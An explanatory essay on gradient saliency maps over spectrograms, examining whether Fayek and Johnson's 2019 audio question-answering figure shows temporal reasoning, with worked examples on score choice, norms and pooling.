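# Gradient saliency maps on spectrograms as evidence of temporal reasoning

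## How a network answers questions about a recording, and the published map

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input matters to a neural network's output, by some chosen measure. For sound, the map usually lies over a spectrogram, which plots a recording with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy as brightness. A gradient saliency map measures sensitivity, so the map's bright regions are where a slight change to the input would change the network's output most.

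Researchers draw such maps because a network otherwise outputs only an answer. The maps become evidence about temporal reasoning when the answer depends on the timing of sounds, as in "what did you hear before the alarm?". If the map is bright just before the alarm, a reader may infer that the network located the alarm, identified the sound before it and answered from that sound. Fayek and Johnson (2019) published such a map in *Temporal Reasoning via Audio Question Answering* and drew a similar conclusion. Their paper describes the data, the network and the figure in enough detail to examine how far that conclusion follows.

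### From recording to answer score

The network's input is a log-mel spectrogram rather than the raw waveform. Fayek and Johnson cut each recording into 25-millisecond frames, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measured the energy of each frame in 64 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as listeners judge pitch, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. According to the documentation of SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, more of the bands belong in the lower part of the spectrum because most of the energy in its example signal is there. Taking the logarithm of each energy compresses the range between quiet and loud. An 80-second clip becomes a grid of 64 rows and about 8,000 columns.

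These spectrogram settings were common. The classifiers in *CNN Architectures for Large-Scale Audio Classification* (2016) use the same frame length, step and number of bands, but the system in *A Simple Fusion of Deep and Shallow Learning for Acoustic Scene Classification* (2018) uses 128 bands and 40-millisecond frames.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the spectrogram. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products, so the output is large where the local pattern resembles the filter. The outputs of one filter, arranged by position, form a feature map. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), an explanatory article on the methods described below, treats a feature map as one detector applied at every location. One map might respond to the sweep of a siren and another to the sharp onset of a slammed door,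 though training doesn't guarantee such a clear division. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, and pooling steps between layers shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Each position in a late grid, called a cell, therefore represents many points of the spectrogram.

Recordings vary in length, but the last part of the network takes a fixed number of inputs. Global pooling produces them by reducing each feature map to one number, in this case its average over all cells. Here 512 feature maps become 512 numbers, and the time axis is lost. A small classifier with one hidden layer turns these numbers into 36 scores, one for each possible answer, and the network gives the answer with the highest score. Since the average doesn't depend on where in the grid the large values lie, any information about the order of sounds must be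 in the values themselves before pooling.

The gradient of an answer score with respect to one of those values is the rate at which the score would change if the value changed slightly while the rest of the layer stayed the same. Standard software can compute the gradients for a whole layer at once, because training a network uses the same kind of calculation. A cell in a late layer has one value per feature map, and so one gradient per feature map. The length of the vector formed by these gradients gives a single number for each cell. Fayek and Johnson published a gradient-norm map, which is made by colouring the cells by this number and stretching the small grid to the size of the spectrogram.

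### The questions: DAQA

Fayek and Johnson built their own dataset, Diagnostic Audio Question Answering (DAQA), from 400 recordings of everyday sounds. The recordings cover 20 event types, such as a dog barking, a door slamming, a crowd applauding or a fire alarm, with 20 examples of each. They recorded 91 themselves and took the other 309 from AudioSet, a large public collection of labelled sound. A program then joined 5 to 12 randomly chosen events to make each of 100,000 clips, letting neighbouring events overlap by up to half a second and adding background noise to half the clips. The training clips last between 10.5 and 178.2 seconds, with a mean of 80.8.

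Because a program assembled the clips, there is an exact record of the order, type, duration and loudness of every event. Fayek and Johnson withheld that record from the question-answering networks, which learned only from recordings, questions and correct answers. Much of the figure's appeal comes from the fact that training didn't include the time of the alarm, so a map that highlights the right moment seems to show that the network learned to find it.

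The questions, 599,294 of them, come from 54 templates with slots for event types and for words such as "before" and "after". The 36 possible answers are "yes", "no", "nothing", the 20 event types and the whole numbers from 0 to 12. Fayek and Johnson sort the templates by skill:

- *Exist* questions ask whether an event occurred.
- *Query* questions ask for an event, such as the shortest sound or the one immediately after the applause.
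- *Compare* questions set two events against each other, for instance by loudness.
- *Count* questions ask how many events meet a condition.
- *Compare-integer* questions ask which of two groups of events is larger.

The paper uses "temporal reasoning" in a wide and a narrow sense. The wide sense covers everything DAQA tests: identifying, locating, comparing and counting events that unfold over time. The narrow sense covers only the templates that contain "before", "after" or an ordinal such as "third", which Fayek and Johnson mark separately in their results by template. "What was the loudest sound?" is temporal in the wide sense, but its answer stays the same if the events are shuffled.

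Questions generated from templates can easily be answerable from their wording alone. If a random event type replaces the dog barking in "was there a dog barking immediately after the door slamming?", the true answer will nearly always be "no", and a network could score well without any audio. Fayek and Johnson therefore rejected questions that left a gap of more than 5% between the most and least common answers to a template. This correction works well for a yes-or-no template, but a correct answer to any individual question could still be a guess, since guessing is right about half the time.

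### How the question steers the network

Nothing in the layers described so far depends on the question. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, had introduced a way to bring it in, feature-wise linear modulation, for questions about pictures. One network processes the question and outputs two numbers for every feature map in certain layers of a second network, which processes the image or the sound. The two numbers are a scale, γ, and a shift, β, and every value in the feature map changes accordingly:

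new value = γ × old value + β

In Fayek and Johnson's audio adaptation, the question network is an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary of it. Their best FiLM model has 12 modulated layers with 128 feature maps each. The question therefore affects how the sound is processed only through 1,536 pairs of numbers.

A scale of zero switches a detector off, a large scale makes it dominate, and a negative scale reverses it. The question seems to affect the network mostly through the scales. Perez and colleagues replaced a trained network's shifts with their averages over the training set, so that the shifts no longer carried any information about the question. Accuracy fell by 1.0%. Doing the same to the scales lowered accuracy by 65.4%.

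Scale and shift are the same at every position in a feature map, so a question about a fire engine can amplify a siren detector but cannot direct the network to the fortieth second. Perez and colleagues explain that the network selects locations indirectly. Once the question has amplified the relevant detectors, regions that contain the relevant features hold large values and other regions do not. The network also receives some information about position directly. Both teams feed each modulated block two extra grids that give every cell's relative position, which for audio means its relative time and frequency, on a scale from −1 to 1. *A Retrospective for "FiLM"*, a later essay by Perez, attributes the method's power to the layers that follow a modulation, which can turn a simple linear change into a complicated one. It also lists the method's lack of built-in assumptions as a weakness,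 since follow-up work often did better by adding structure suited to the task.

FiLM's scales depend only on the question, so for "what came before the alarm?" they are the same whether the alarm comes at the start of the clip or at the end. Fayek and Johnson's own design, MALiMo (Multiple Auxiliary Controllers for Linear Modulation), keeps the question controller and adds a second one, also an LSTM, that takes in the recording. It processes a coarse version of the sound's features, averaged over blocks of eight by eight cells, from beginning to end and produces further scales and shifts. The network can then adjust its detectors to the recording as well as to the question. *Feature-wise transformations* uses the term "self-conditioned" for designs in which a network's own activations set its modulation.

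The second controller makes any map drawn from a late layer harder to interpret. Each value in the layer is multiplied by a scale that depends on a summary of the whole clip, so it no longer reflects only the sound around its cell.

### How accurate the networks were

The table gives test accuracy in percent for five of the models in Fayek and Johnson. The stacked-attention model computes explicit weights over regions of the recording before it answers.

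| Model | Exist | Query | Count | Compare | Compare integers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each template | 52.02 | 7.52 | 32.54 | 51.41 | 52.05 | 39.72 |
| LSTM on the question alone | 54.20 | 13.09 | 34.22 | 61.23 | 51.04 | 44.53 |
| Stacked attention | 75.52 | 45.68 | 57.10 | 61.67 | 70.50 | 61.48 |
| FiLM, 12 layers | 82.92 | 80.13 | 79.74 | 69.83 | 93.68 | 78.33 |
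| MALiMo, 6 blocks | 91.08 | 90.60 | 86.35 | 86.53 | 97.04 | 88.86 |

Fayek and Johnson take the small gap between the top two rows as a sign that the questions reveal little about their answers. That is fair overall, but not for the comparison questions. On those, the LSTM reaches 61.23% without any audio, about ten points better than always giving the most common answer and level with the stacked-attention model, which does receive the audio. A likely reason is that event types differ in typical loudness and duration, so a network can often guess which of two named sounds was louder. A correct answer to a comparison is therefore weaker evidence that a network used the audio than a correct answer to a query, where a network given only the question reaches just 13%.

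MALiMo performs much better than FiLM, and the two models are reasonably comparable. MALiMo's six blocks each stack two FiLM layers, so it is about as deep as the twelve-layer FiLM, though its second controller raises the total from 9.79 to 13.20 million parameters. To test whether extra capacity explained the gain, Fayek and Johnson doubled the size of FiLM's question controller. The best of those larger models reached 73.87%, below the smaller FiLM. Among the question groups, comparisons improve most from FiLM to MALiMo, by almost 17 points. When the results are broken down by template, most of the improvement is on questions with "before", "after" or an ordinal.

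That pattern is decent evidence that a controller with access to the recording helps with questions about order. The evidence comes from accuracy and doesn't depend on the saliency map. The pattern does depend on having many training questions. When Fayek and Johnson trained the six-block model with one question per clip instead of about five, it scored 41.63%, less than the question-only LSTM scored with the full set.

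These results date from 2019 and come from small networks trained from scratch on one synthetic dataset. Research on temporal questions has since moved towards audio language models, which are large language models that take both encoded sound and text as input. For example, *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding* (2026) contains 1,657 questions about which of four sounds starts first, ends last or lasts longest.

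### The 2019 saliency figure

For their figure, Fayek and Johnson asked the six-block MALiMo four questions about one clip from the validation set. The top panel shows the clip's spectrogram with the events labelled. Below it are four copies of the spectrogram, each overlaid with the gradient-norm map for one question. The last column of this table follows from the wording of the questions and is not in the paper.

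| Question, slightly shortened | Answer | Could a different order of the same events change the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the second sound resemble a fire engine passing by? | No | Yes |
| Was there a fire truck passing by just before the alarm? | No | Yes |
| Did a crowd babble fewer times than a storm thundered? | Yes | No |
| How many sounds were there after the first? | Six | No |

The last question can be answered without knowing the order of events. A clip of seven events always has six after the first, so counting them all and subtracting one is enough. The question still looks temporal and belongs to the narrow class because it contains both "after" and an ordinal. Only the two fire-engine questions require knowing the order.

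Fayek and Johnson conclude from the maps that "the model learned to attend to the times and events of interest" when it reasons about time. Their example is the question about the fire truck and the alarm. The map is brightest over the segment just before the alarm, where a person would check, and the network correctly answers "no".

"Attend" is a loose word here, since the figure shows the size of a gradient. Unlike the stacked-attention model, MALiMo has no attention layer that assigns weights to moments. Its global average counts every cell equally. Fayek and Johnson note that their models must process an entire clip even to name its first sound.

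Perez and colleagues had already drawn a conclusion about reasoning from a picture of locations. They plotted where in an image their network's pooled features came from. In one example the features came from the object that the answer named, and in another from all the objects that the question mentioned. They took this as a sign that the network reasons throughout its layers. But their pictures use a different measure. The original FiLM network pools by taking the maximum of each feature map, so each pooled number can be traced to the cell that supplied it. Fayek and Johnson's network pools by averaging, so every cell contributes, and the gradient measures how much the score would respond to a change in a cell, not how large that cell's contribution was.

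One strength of the figure is that all four maps come from the same recording, so the differences between them must come from the question or from the answer whose score Fayek and Johnson differentiated. But the figure covers a single clip, with no count of how often the bright region falls in the right place across the other clips. The showcase answer is a "no", which a guess would get right about half the time. Fayek and Johnson also report that the network's most frequent confusion among sound types is between a fire engine and a car passing by, and the event in question is one of these.

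### Sensitivity, use and order

The sentence about attending to the times of interest combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that the answer score is sensitive to small changes in a late layer's values at the bright cells. A gradient-norm map shows this directly if it is calculated correctly, because the gradient measures sensitivity. The claim applies to changes around the values that the layer takes for this recording and this question.

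A bright region shows that the score is sensitive to the sound there, but this does not establish that the network used that sound to reach its answer. Suppose a score equals 2a + 0.1b, where a is currently 0 and b is 50. The gradient is twenty times larger for a than for b, so a map would highlight a, even though the entire score of 5 comes from b. A real network has many thousands of such values and a non-linear classifier on top, and the gap between sensitivity and use may be small or large in any given case. Finding out requires an intervention, such as removing the highlighted sound from the recording and measuring how the score changes.

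That the network reasons about order is a still stronger claim. For the fire-truck question, it would mean that the network's answer depended on where the alarm was, which sound came just before it, and whether that sound was a fire truck. Showing that the network used the right segment does not establish this, because a network that only checked for a fire truck anywhere in the clip could also answer "no". A test would keep the same sounds and change their order. If a fire truck comes directly before the alarm in one version of the clip and directly after it in another, the answer should switch from "yes" to "no".

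## Computing the map: which score, which layer, which norm

Even the claim that an answer score is sensitive to the bright cells depends on choices that a researcher makes along the way. Two people can start from the same network, recording and question and get bright regions in different places, because one differentiated the score for "no" and the other the sum of all 36 scores. The procedure itself is short:

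1. Run the trained network on the recording and the question, and store the values of the chosen layer. Call the value of feature map k at frequency row i and time column j Aₖ(i,j).
2. Pick a single number, s, to differentiate, such as the score of the answer that the network gave.
3. Backpropagate s to the chosen layer, which means applying the chain rule backwards through the network, layer by layer. The result is one gradient for every stored value: gₖ(i,j) = ∂s/∂Aₖ(i,j).
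4. At each cell, take the length of the vector of gradients over all feature maps: M(i,j) = √( Σₖ gₖ(i,j)² ).
5. Enlarge the grid M to the size of the spectrogram.
6. Lay it over the spectrogram as colour.

If a cell has gradients of 3, −4 and 0 across three feature maps, its value is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. MALiMo uses batch normalisation, which during training rescales values by the statistics of all the recordings in a batch. The network therefore has to run in evaluation mode, which uses stored statistics, or the map will depend on the other recordings in the batch.

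### From pixels to a late layer

Gradient saliency began with photographs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradients. A small change to a pixel with a large gradient therefore changes the score a lot. A colour pixel has three gradients, one for each colour channel, and the paper uses the largest absolute value among them rather than the length of the vector they form.

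Pixel-level gradients are detailed but noisy, and they hardly depend on the answer. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that pixel-level methods gave nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph containing both. They preferred the last convolutional layers, where the features are closer to meaningful parts of objects and still have positions, but the grid is coarse. *There and Back Again* (2020) treats this as a trade-off between resolution and distinctiveness, and combines maps from several layers to get some of each.

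Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, drew gradient-norm maps from a late layer of a network that answered questions about images from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple coloured objects. One network translated each question into a program of small steps, and a second ran the program with one module per step. To make the map, they differentiated the sum of all the answer scores with respect to the last module's output, a grid of 14 by 14 cells with 128 feature maps.

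Johnson and colleagues concluded from the maps that the model attends to the correct objects. Their better evidence comes from examples in which they replaced one module with another, such as "left" with "right", and both the answer and the map changed drastically. Unlike a map of a single question, these examples tie the map to a known change in the computation.

Justin Johnson is also the second author of the 2019 audio paper, which applies nearly the same method to spectrograms. One difference is that, after the mapped layer, the 2017 classifier gave each grid position its own weights, whereas the audio network averages over all cells, which changes what a map can show.

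It is also unclear which layer Fayek and Johnson used. They describe it as the final convolution layer in the main module before the classifier, which could mean the end of the last modulated block, with 128 feature maps, or the 512-filter convolution that follows it. In the 2017 network, the corresponding 512-filter convolution belongs to the classifier.

For MALiMo, a gradient at any late layer also misses the recording's influence through the second controller. The controller's scales have already been applied by the final layer, so a gradient there doesn't reflect how a different alarm sound would have changed them. A gradient at the spectrogram is noisier, but it includes both routes by which the recording affects the output.

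### Which score

Networks like these turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, pₐ = exp(sₐ) / Σ exp(s), where the sum runs over all the answers. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum with respect to any layer is zero everywhere. A map computed from this sum is blank or, if the software stretches the colours to fill the scale, shows only rounding errors. Johnson and colleagues avoided this by summing the scores before the softmax.

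Taking the gradient of the summed scores can hide a value that determines the answer. Suppose a network with two possible answers scores "yes" as 2x and "no" as −2x, where x is one value in the layer. The answer depends entirely on x, but the two scores always sum to zero, so the gradient of the sum is 0 and the map is dark at x. The margin, "yes" minus "no", is 4x and has a gradient of 4.

If a value z at another cell adds 10z to both scores, they become 2x + 10z for "yes" and −2x + 10z for "no". The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so z does not affect the probabilities or the answer.

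| Number differentiated | Gradient for x | Gradient for z |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of both scores | 0 | 20 |
| Score of "yes" | 2 | 10 |
| "Yes" minus "no" | 4 | 0 |
| Probability of "yes", at x = 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sum's map is bright only where the answer doesn't depend on the sound. The map for the "yes" score alone is a little better, but it is still brightest at z.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to every score can change the scores' gradients arbitrarily without changing the training loss, so training does not penalize such a term. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) builds on the same invariance of the softmax. According to *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), two training runs could produce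 networks that behave identically near a given input but have very different maps.

These results show what can happen, but the size of the shared term in a particular trained network has to be measured. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* leaves open why real gradients are so often well structured when nothing in the loss requires it. The check takes only one more backward pass, to compute the map for another score.

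There are reasons to compute the map from the score of one chosen answer. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the score to the probability when they generated typical images of a class, because a class's probability can rise when only the scores of other classes fall. Selvaraju and colleagues also used the score for questions about pictures. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

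The answer to a yes-or-no question about sound depends on which of the two scores is higher. Evidence that lowers "yes" favours "no" as much as evidence that raises "no", so the margin between the scores seems a better choice than either score alone. It also cancels any term that the two scores share. When there are many possible answers, using the margin requires choosing a rival. For "what did you hear before the alarm?", the rival might be the runner-up or a particular confusion of interest, such as a car in place of a fire engine. The logarithm of the chosen answer's probability avoids this choice by comparing that answer with all the others at once, and it cancels shared terms too.

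The plain probability is less convenient. With two answers, the gradient of the probability p equals the margin's gradient multiplied by p(1 − p), which is tiny when the network is confident. In the example above, at x = 2, the probability of "yes" is 0.9997 and its gradient is about 0.001, while the margin's gradient is still 4. The multiplier is the same at every cell, so it weakens the whole map without changing its pattern.

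The choice between scores and probabilities also affects measured results. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the performance of gradient-based methods varied considerably between the two. These methods localised better with scores, while Grad-CAM-family methods tended to do better with probabilities.

Fayek and Johnson describe their maps as "norms of the gradient of the predicted answer scores". The plural "scores" could mean that they differentiated the sum of all 36 answer scores, since the 2017 paper uses the same phrase after "the sum of". In that case, the scores for "dog barking" and "seven" counted as much as those for "yes" and "no" in the map for the fire-truck question. Or, for each of the four panels, they may have differentiated only the score of the predicted answer, which is "no" for the fire-truck question.

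### Which quantity

Once the score is chosen, there are still many ways to turn it into a map. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that one prediction can be divided among many inputs in infinitely many ways. Researchers narrow these down by requiring certain properties, such as that the shares add up to the prediction. The table gives formulas for the main methods at a layer, although integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are more often applied at the input.

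| Map | Value at cell (i,j) |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | √( Σₖ gₖ(i,j)² ) |
| Gradient times activation (HiResCAM) | Σₖ gₖ(i,j) · Aₖ(i,j) |
| Grad-CAM | Σₖ ḡₖ · Aₖ(i,j), with negative results set to 0; ḡₖ is the average of gₖ over all cells |
| Integrated gradients | Σₖ (Aₖ(i,j) − A⁰ₖ(i,j)) · (average of gₖ(i,j) on the straight path from a baseline A⁰ to A) |
| SmoothGrad | Any gradient map, with gₖ(i,j) averaged over n copies of the input with random noise added |

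The gradient norm discards the sign, so a cell where increasing a feature would raise the score for "no" looks the same as a cell where it would lower that score. For example, if "yes" scores 2x and "no" scores −2x, the two answers have identical maps. In the same backdoor benchmark, however, gradient-based methods consistently did better with absolute values, and a reader who only wants to know where the score is sensitive doesn't need the sign.

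The choice of norm also affects which cells look brighter. Suppose cell P has gradients 3, 0, 0, 0 and cell Q has 2, 2, 2, 2. P is brighter under the 2013 rule, which takes the largest absolute value (3 against 2). Q is brighter if we take the Euclidean length (4 against 3) or the sum of absolute values (8 against 3). Fayek and Johnson don't specify which norm they use, but they probably mean Euclidean length.

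A less obvious weakness is that the norm depends on the scale of each feature map. If the values in one feature map were ten times larger and the weights that follow it ten times smaller, the network would give the same scores. But the gradients for that feature map would be ten times smaller, so it would contribute almost nothing to the norm. Wang and colleagues list as a desirable property that networks computing the same function get the same attributions, and a gradient norm at a hidden layer doesn't guarantee this.

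Gradient times activation is unaffected by that change of units. It also keeps the sign, and it comes closer to measuring each input's contribution than the gradient alone, which measures sensitivity. For the earlier score of 2a + 0.1b, with a at 0 and b at 50, it assigns 0 to a and 5 to b, the amounts they add to the score.

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its gradient averaged over all cells. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values in the weighted sum to zero because they wanted only the regions that support the chosen answer. Reversing the sign of the gradients shows the regions that count against the answer, which might be more interesting when the answer to a question about a fire truck is "no."

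"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" tested its method by covering patches of 2,510 images and measuring how the score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.254 with Grad-CAM maps, compared with 0.168 for maps from guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method. Grad-CAM's correlation is higher but still weak.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients. Suppose a feature map has the value 4 at both P and Q, and the score multiplies the value at P by 2 and the value at Q by 0, so the score of 8 comes entirely from P. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to 1 and gives both cells the value 4, which highlights Q even though it contributes nothing to the score. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient and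 gives 8 at P and 0 at Q.

HiResCAM provably shows exactly what each location adds to the score if a single fully connected layer follows the mapped layer. MALiMo has a hidden layer of 1,024 units before its scores, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Experiments comparing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM also show that a map can look better without explaining the network's scores more accurately. In one network, Grad-CAM overlapped the labelled objects slightly more than HiResCAM did (31.8% against 29.1%). For most types of object, the people who compared 250 pairs of maps more often judged Grad-CAM to be better focused on the object. Yet HiResCAM explained this network's scores exactly, because the network ended in one fully connected layer.

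Integrated gradients handles saturation. If an alarm detector's score equals the loudness x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so the gradient norm and gradient times activation are both 0 despite the alarm. Integrated gradients averages the gradient from the baseline x = 0 to x = 2, which gives 0.5, and multiplies it by the distance of 2 to attribute the full score of 1 to the alarm. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the recording's score and the baseline's.

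The baseline must be chosen carefully for sound. The usual choice is zero, to represent the absence of features. But Fayek and Johnson normalised each frequency band to an average of zero over the training set, so an input of zeros to their network is a steady noise at average level, while silence would be a negative number in every band.

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input because gradients can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical inputs. This adds two settings, the number of copies and the strength of the noise. When the map uses a norm, the order of averaging and taking the norm also matters. For example, if two copies give gradients of 1 and −1, averaging first gives a norm of 0, while taking the norms first gives an average of 1.

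In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) adapt integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to wavelets, short wave patterns of different durations that together make up a recording. They argue that heatmaps on a two-dimensional picture of sound distort its structure and fail to show what kind of pattern mattered. This objection probably matters less for questions about when something happened, because a spectrogram keeps the time axis.

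### Enlarging and colouring the map

The grid of a late layer is much coarser than the spectrogram, so upsampling fills in most of the finished picture. Bilinear interpolation, a common choice, draws a smooth ramp between a cell with the value 0 and a neighbour with the value 1, although the network produced none of the values in between. The result is a rounded bright spot that seems to peak at a precise moment. Drawing each cell as a plain block looks cruder but shows the map's actual resolution.

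Software often also rescales each map to its own maximum, so a map that peaks at 10 and one that peaks at 0.001 look equally vivid. In a figure like the 2019 one, which shows four questions in adjacent panels, a question whose answer barely depends on the recording could still get a bright patch. If the software also subtracts the minimum, values between 0.99 and 1.00 fill the whole colour range, and an almost flat map appears to have a clear focus. Printing the minimum and maximum beside each panel prevents both misreadings.

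Overlaying the saliency map on the spectrogram can also mislead, because loud sounds are already bright on a spectrogram and show through a half-transparent map. Readers can then mistake loudness for saliency. Showing a copy of the map without the spectrogram prevents this.

### What a paper needs to report

The table lists the details that another researcher would need to reproduce a map, with what Fayek and Johnson's text and caption provide.

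| Detail | In the 2019 paper |
|---|---|
| Network, recording and question | Six-block MALiMo and four questions; the clip is from the validation set but has no identifier |
| Score: which answer or answers, before or after the softmax | "Predicted answer scores" |
| Layer: exact position, and size of its grid | Final convolution before the classifier; no grid size |
| Quantity: type of norm, treatment of sign, any baseline or noise | Norm of the gradient; no type |
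| Method of enlargement | "Upsampled"; no method |
| Colour scale, with each map's minimum and maximum | None |
| Reason for choosing this example | None |

Most of these details take only a few words to report. The grid, before enlargement or rescaling, is also small enough to publish as numbers, so readers can redraw the map with a different colour scale or compare it with their own.

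## What the pooling layer does to the map

A gradient at a late layer passes only through the layers after it. If those layers treat every cell alike, every cell gets the same gradient and the map is flat, whatever the recording contains. Knowing which patterns the later layers allow in the map therefore helps when interpreting a bright region.

*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, describes a gradient as a sum over all the paths from a value to the output, where each path is a product of factors. Linear layers such as convolutions supply fixed weights, while other layers supply factors that depend on the input. For example, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so it acts as a switch with a factor of 0 for a negative value and 1 for a positive one.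 Max pooling also acts as a switch, with a factor of 1 for the largest value and 0 for all the others.

### Four ways to end a network

Suppose a layer has two feature maps, each with four cells that represent four successive moments in a recording. The rest of the network reduces each feature map to one number, and the answer score is 3 times the first number plus 4 times the second.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
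|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in feature map 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Value in feature map 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Gradient norm, average pooling | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Gradient norm, ReLU then average pooling | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Contribution to the score, ReLU then average pooling | 2 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Gradient norm, max pooling | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With plain average pooling, each value has a weight of 1/4 in its feature map's average, so the gradients are 3/4 and 4/4 at every cell, and the norm is √(0.75² + 1²) = 1.25. For networks with one fully connected layer after the pooling, Draelos and Carin derive that the gradient is the feature map's weight divided by the number of cells.

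The map stays flat if the classifier is more complicated. Write the score as f(p₁, p₂, …), where pₖ is the average of feature map k over N cells. The chain rule gives

∂s/∂Aₖ(i,j) = (1/N) · ∂f/∂pₖ

and nothing on the right-hand side depends on the position (i,j). A different recording can change the overall level of the map but not its shape. The level also falls as clips get longer, because N grows. In DAQA, the same slope ∂f/∂pₖ gives gradients about seventeen times smaller in the longest training clip than in the shortest.

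Gradient times activation still varies between cells in this case, because it multiplies the constant gradients by activations that differ. The results are 1.25, 1.25, 1.75 and −4.5.

A ReLU between the mapped values and the pooling makes the map vary from cell to cell. At cell 1 only the second feature map is positive, so only its gradient of 1 remains. Cell 2 keeps only the gradient of 0.75, cell 3 keeps both, and cell 4 keeps neither. The map now shows which feature maps are positive at each cell but not how large their values are, so changing the 3 at cell 2 to 300 would leave it unchanged.

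This can put the cells in the wrong order. After the ReLU, cell 2 contributes 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 to the score, cell 1 contributes 4 × 2/4 = 2, and cell 3 contributes (3 × 1 + 4 × 1)/4 = 1.75. The gradient norm ranks these three active cells in the reverse order. Cell 3 is brightest because both feature maps are active there, though only weakly.

Many newer networks replace the ReLU with a smoother function such as GELU. Its slope changes more gradually than the ReLU's, but it is still close to 0 for strongly negative values and close to 1 for strongly positive ones, so the map barely reflects differences among large values.

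Max pooling keeps only the cell with the largest value in each feature map. Here that is cell 2 in the first feature map, with a gradient of 3, and cell 1 in the second, with a gradient of 4. The norm again ranks them wrongly, since cell 2 contributes 9 to the score and cell 1 contributes 8. Cell 3 would still be black even if it held 2.99 in the first feature map, just below the maximum. If a dog barks twice in a recording and one bark gives a slightly larger value in the barking detector, that feature map marks only that bark, which would be misleading in a figure about a counting question.

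Johnson and colleagues used the fourth ending for their pictures of coloured objects. The final feature maps were flattened into one long list of numbers, so the classifier could give every position its own weights. If the classifier were a single fully connected layer, the gradient at each cell would be that cell's weights, and the map could have any shape but would be the same for every image. Their 2017 classifier had hidden layers, whose units respond differently to different images, so its maps could vary with the image and the question.

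Flattening needs a grid of fixed size, so it suits images of equal dimensions but not MALiMo's recordings, which vary in length. The method used for the 2019 figure therefore came from a network where cells can differ freely, but was applied to one where they may not be able to differ at all, depending on the layer.

### Which layer MALiMo's map could come from

The 512 filters between MALiMo's last modulated block and its global average pooling are 1×1, so each combines the feature maps at a single cell. Fayek and Johnson mention ReLUs inside the blocks and in the classifier, but none between this convolution and the pooling.

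Their phrase "final convolution layer" literally refers to this 1×1 convolution, but a map of its output would have to be flat, and the published map is brightest just before the alarm.

Going back one step, to the output of the last modulated block, doesn't solve the problem. The 1×1 convolution is linear and applies the same weights at every cell, so without a ReLU after it the gradient is still the same everywhere. There must be something non-linear between the mapped values and the pooling. The description leaves at least three candidates:

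| Values that the map could come from | What this reading assumes | What a cell's brightness depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the 1×1 convolution | The network has a ReLU after this convolution, which the paper omits | Which of 512 feature maps are on |
| Output of the last modulated block | The same omitted ReLU | Which of the 512 are on, mixed through the weights of the 1×1 filters |
| Output of the last 3×3 convolution inside that block | The 1×1 convolution counts as part of the classifier | Which of 128 feature maps are on after modulation |

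The third reading seems the most natural, because it needs no missing ReLU and treats the 512-filter convolution as the 2017 network did. The modulation and a ReLU both come after this 3×3 convolution. For feature map k, the gradient at a cell is then

(1/N) · uₖ · bₖ · γₖ if the feature map is on at that cell, and 0 if it is off,

where uₖ is the slope of the score with respect to the feature map's average after the block, bₖ is the fixed scale from batch normalisation and γₖ is the modulation scale. All of these numbers are the same at every cell, so the whole shape of the map comes from the pattern of on and off.

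The other two readings also give a map of switches. If any of the three is right, the bright segment before the alarm means that the score is sensitive to feature maps that were on there. The segment would look the same whether a sound activated them strongly or only just activated them.

The question also affects the switches in the third reading. A feature map is on wherever its scaled value plus the shift β is positive. A large positive β can turn it on throughout the clip, which brightens every cell by the same rule, and a large negative β can turn it off throughout. Only feature maps that are on in some cells and off in others give the saliency map its shape. Two questions about one recording can therefore produce different saliency maps by setting different thresholds, even if the convolution responds to the sounds in the same way.

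This argument is derived from the published description of MALiMo and is not itself a published finding. The paper doesn't settle which reading is correct. The model definition in Fayek and Johnson's released code would be the place to check for a ReLU after the 1×1 convolution, though identifying the exact layer behind the figure might also require the plotting code.

### Patterns from strides and pooling

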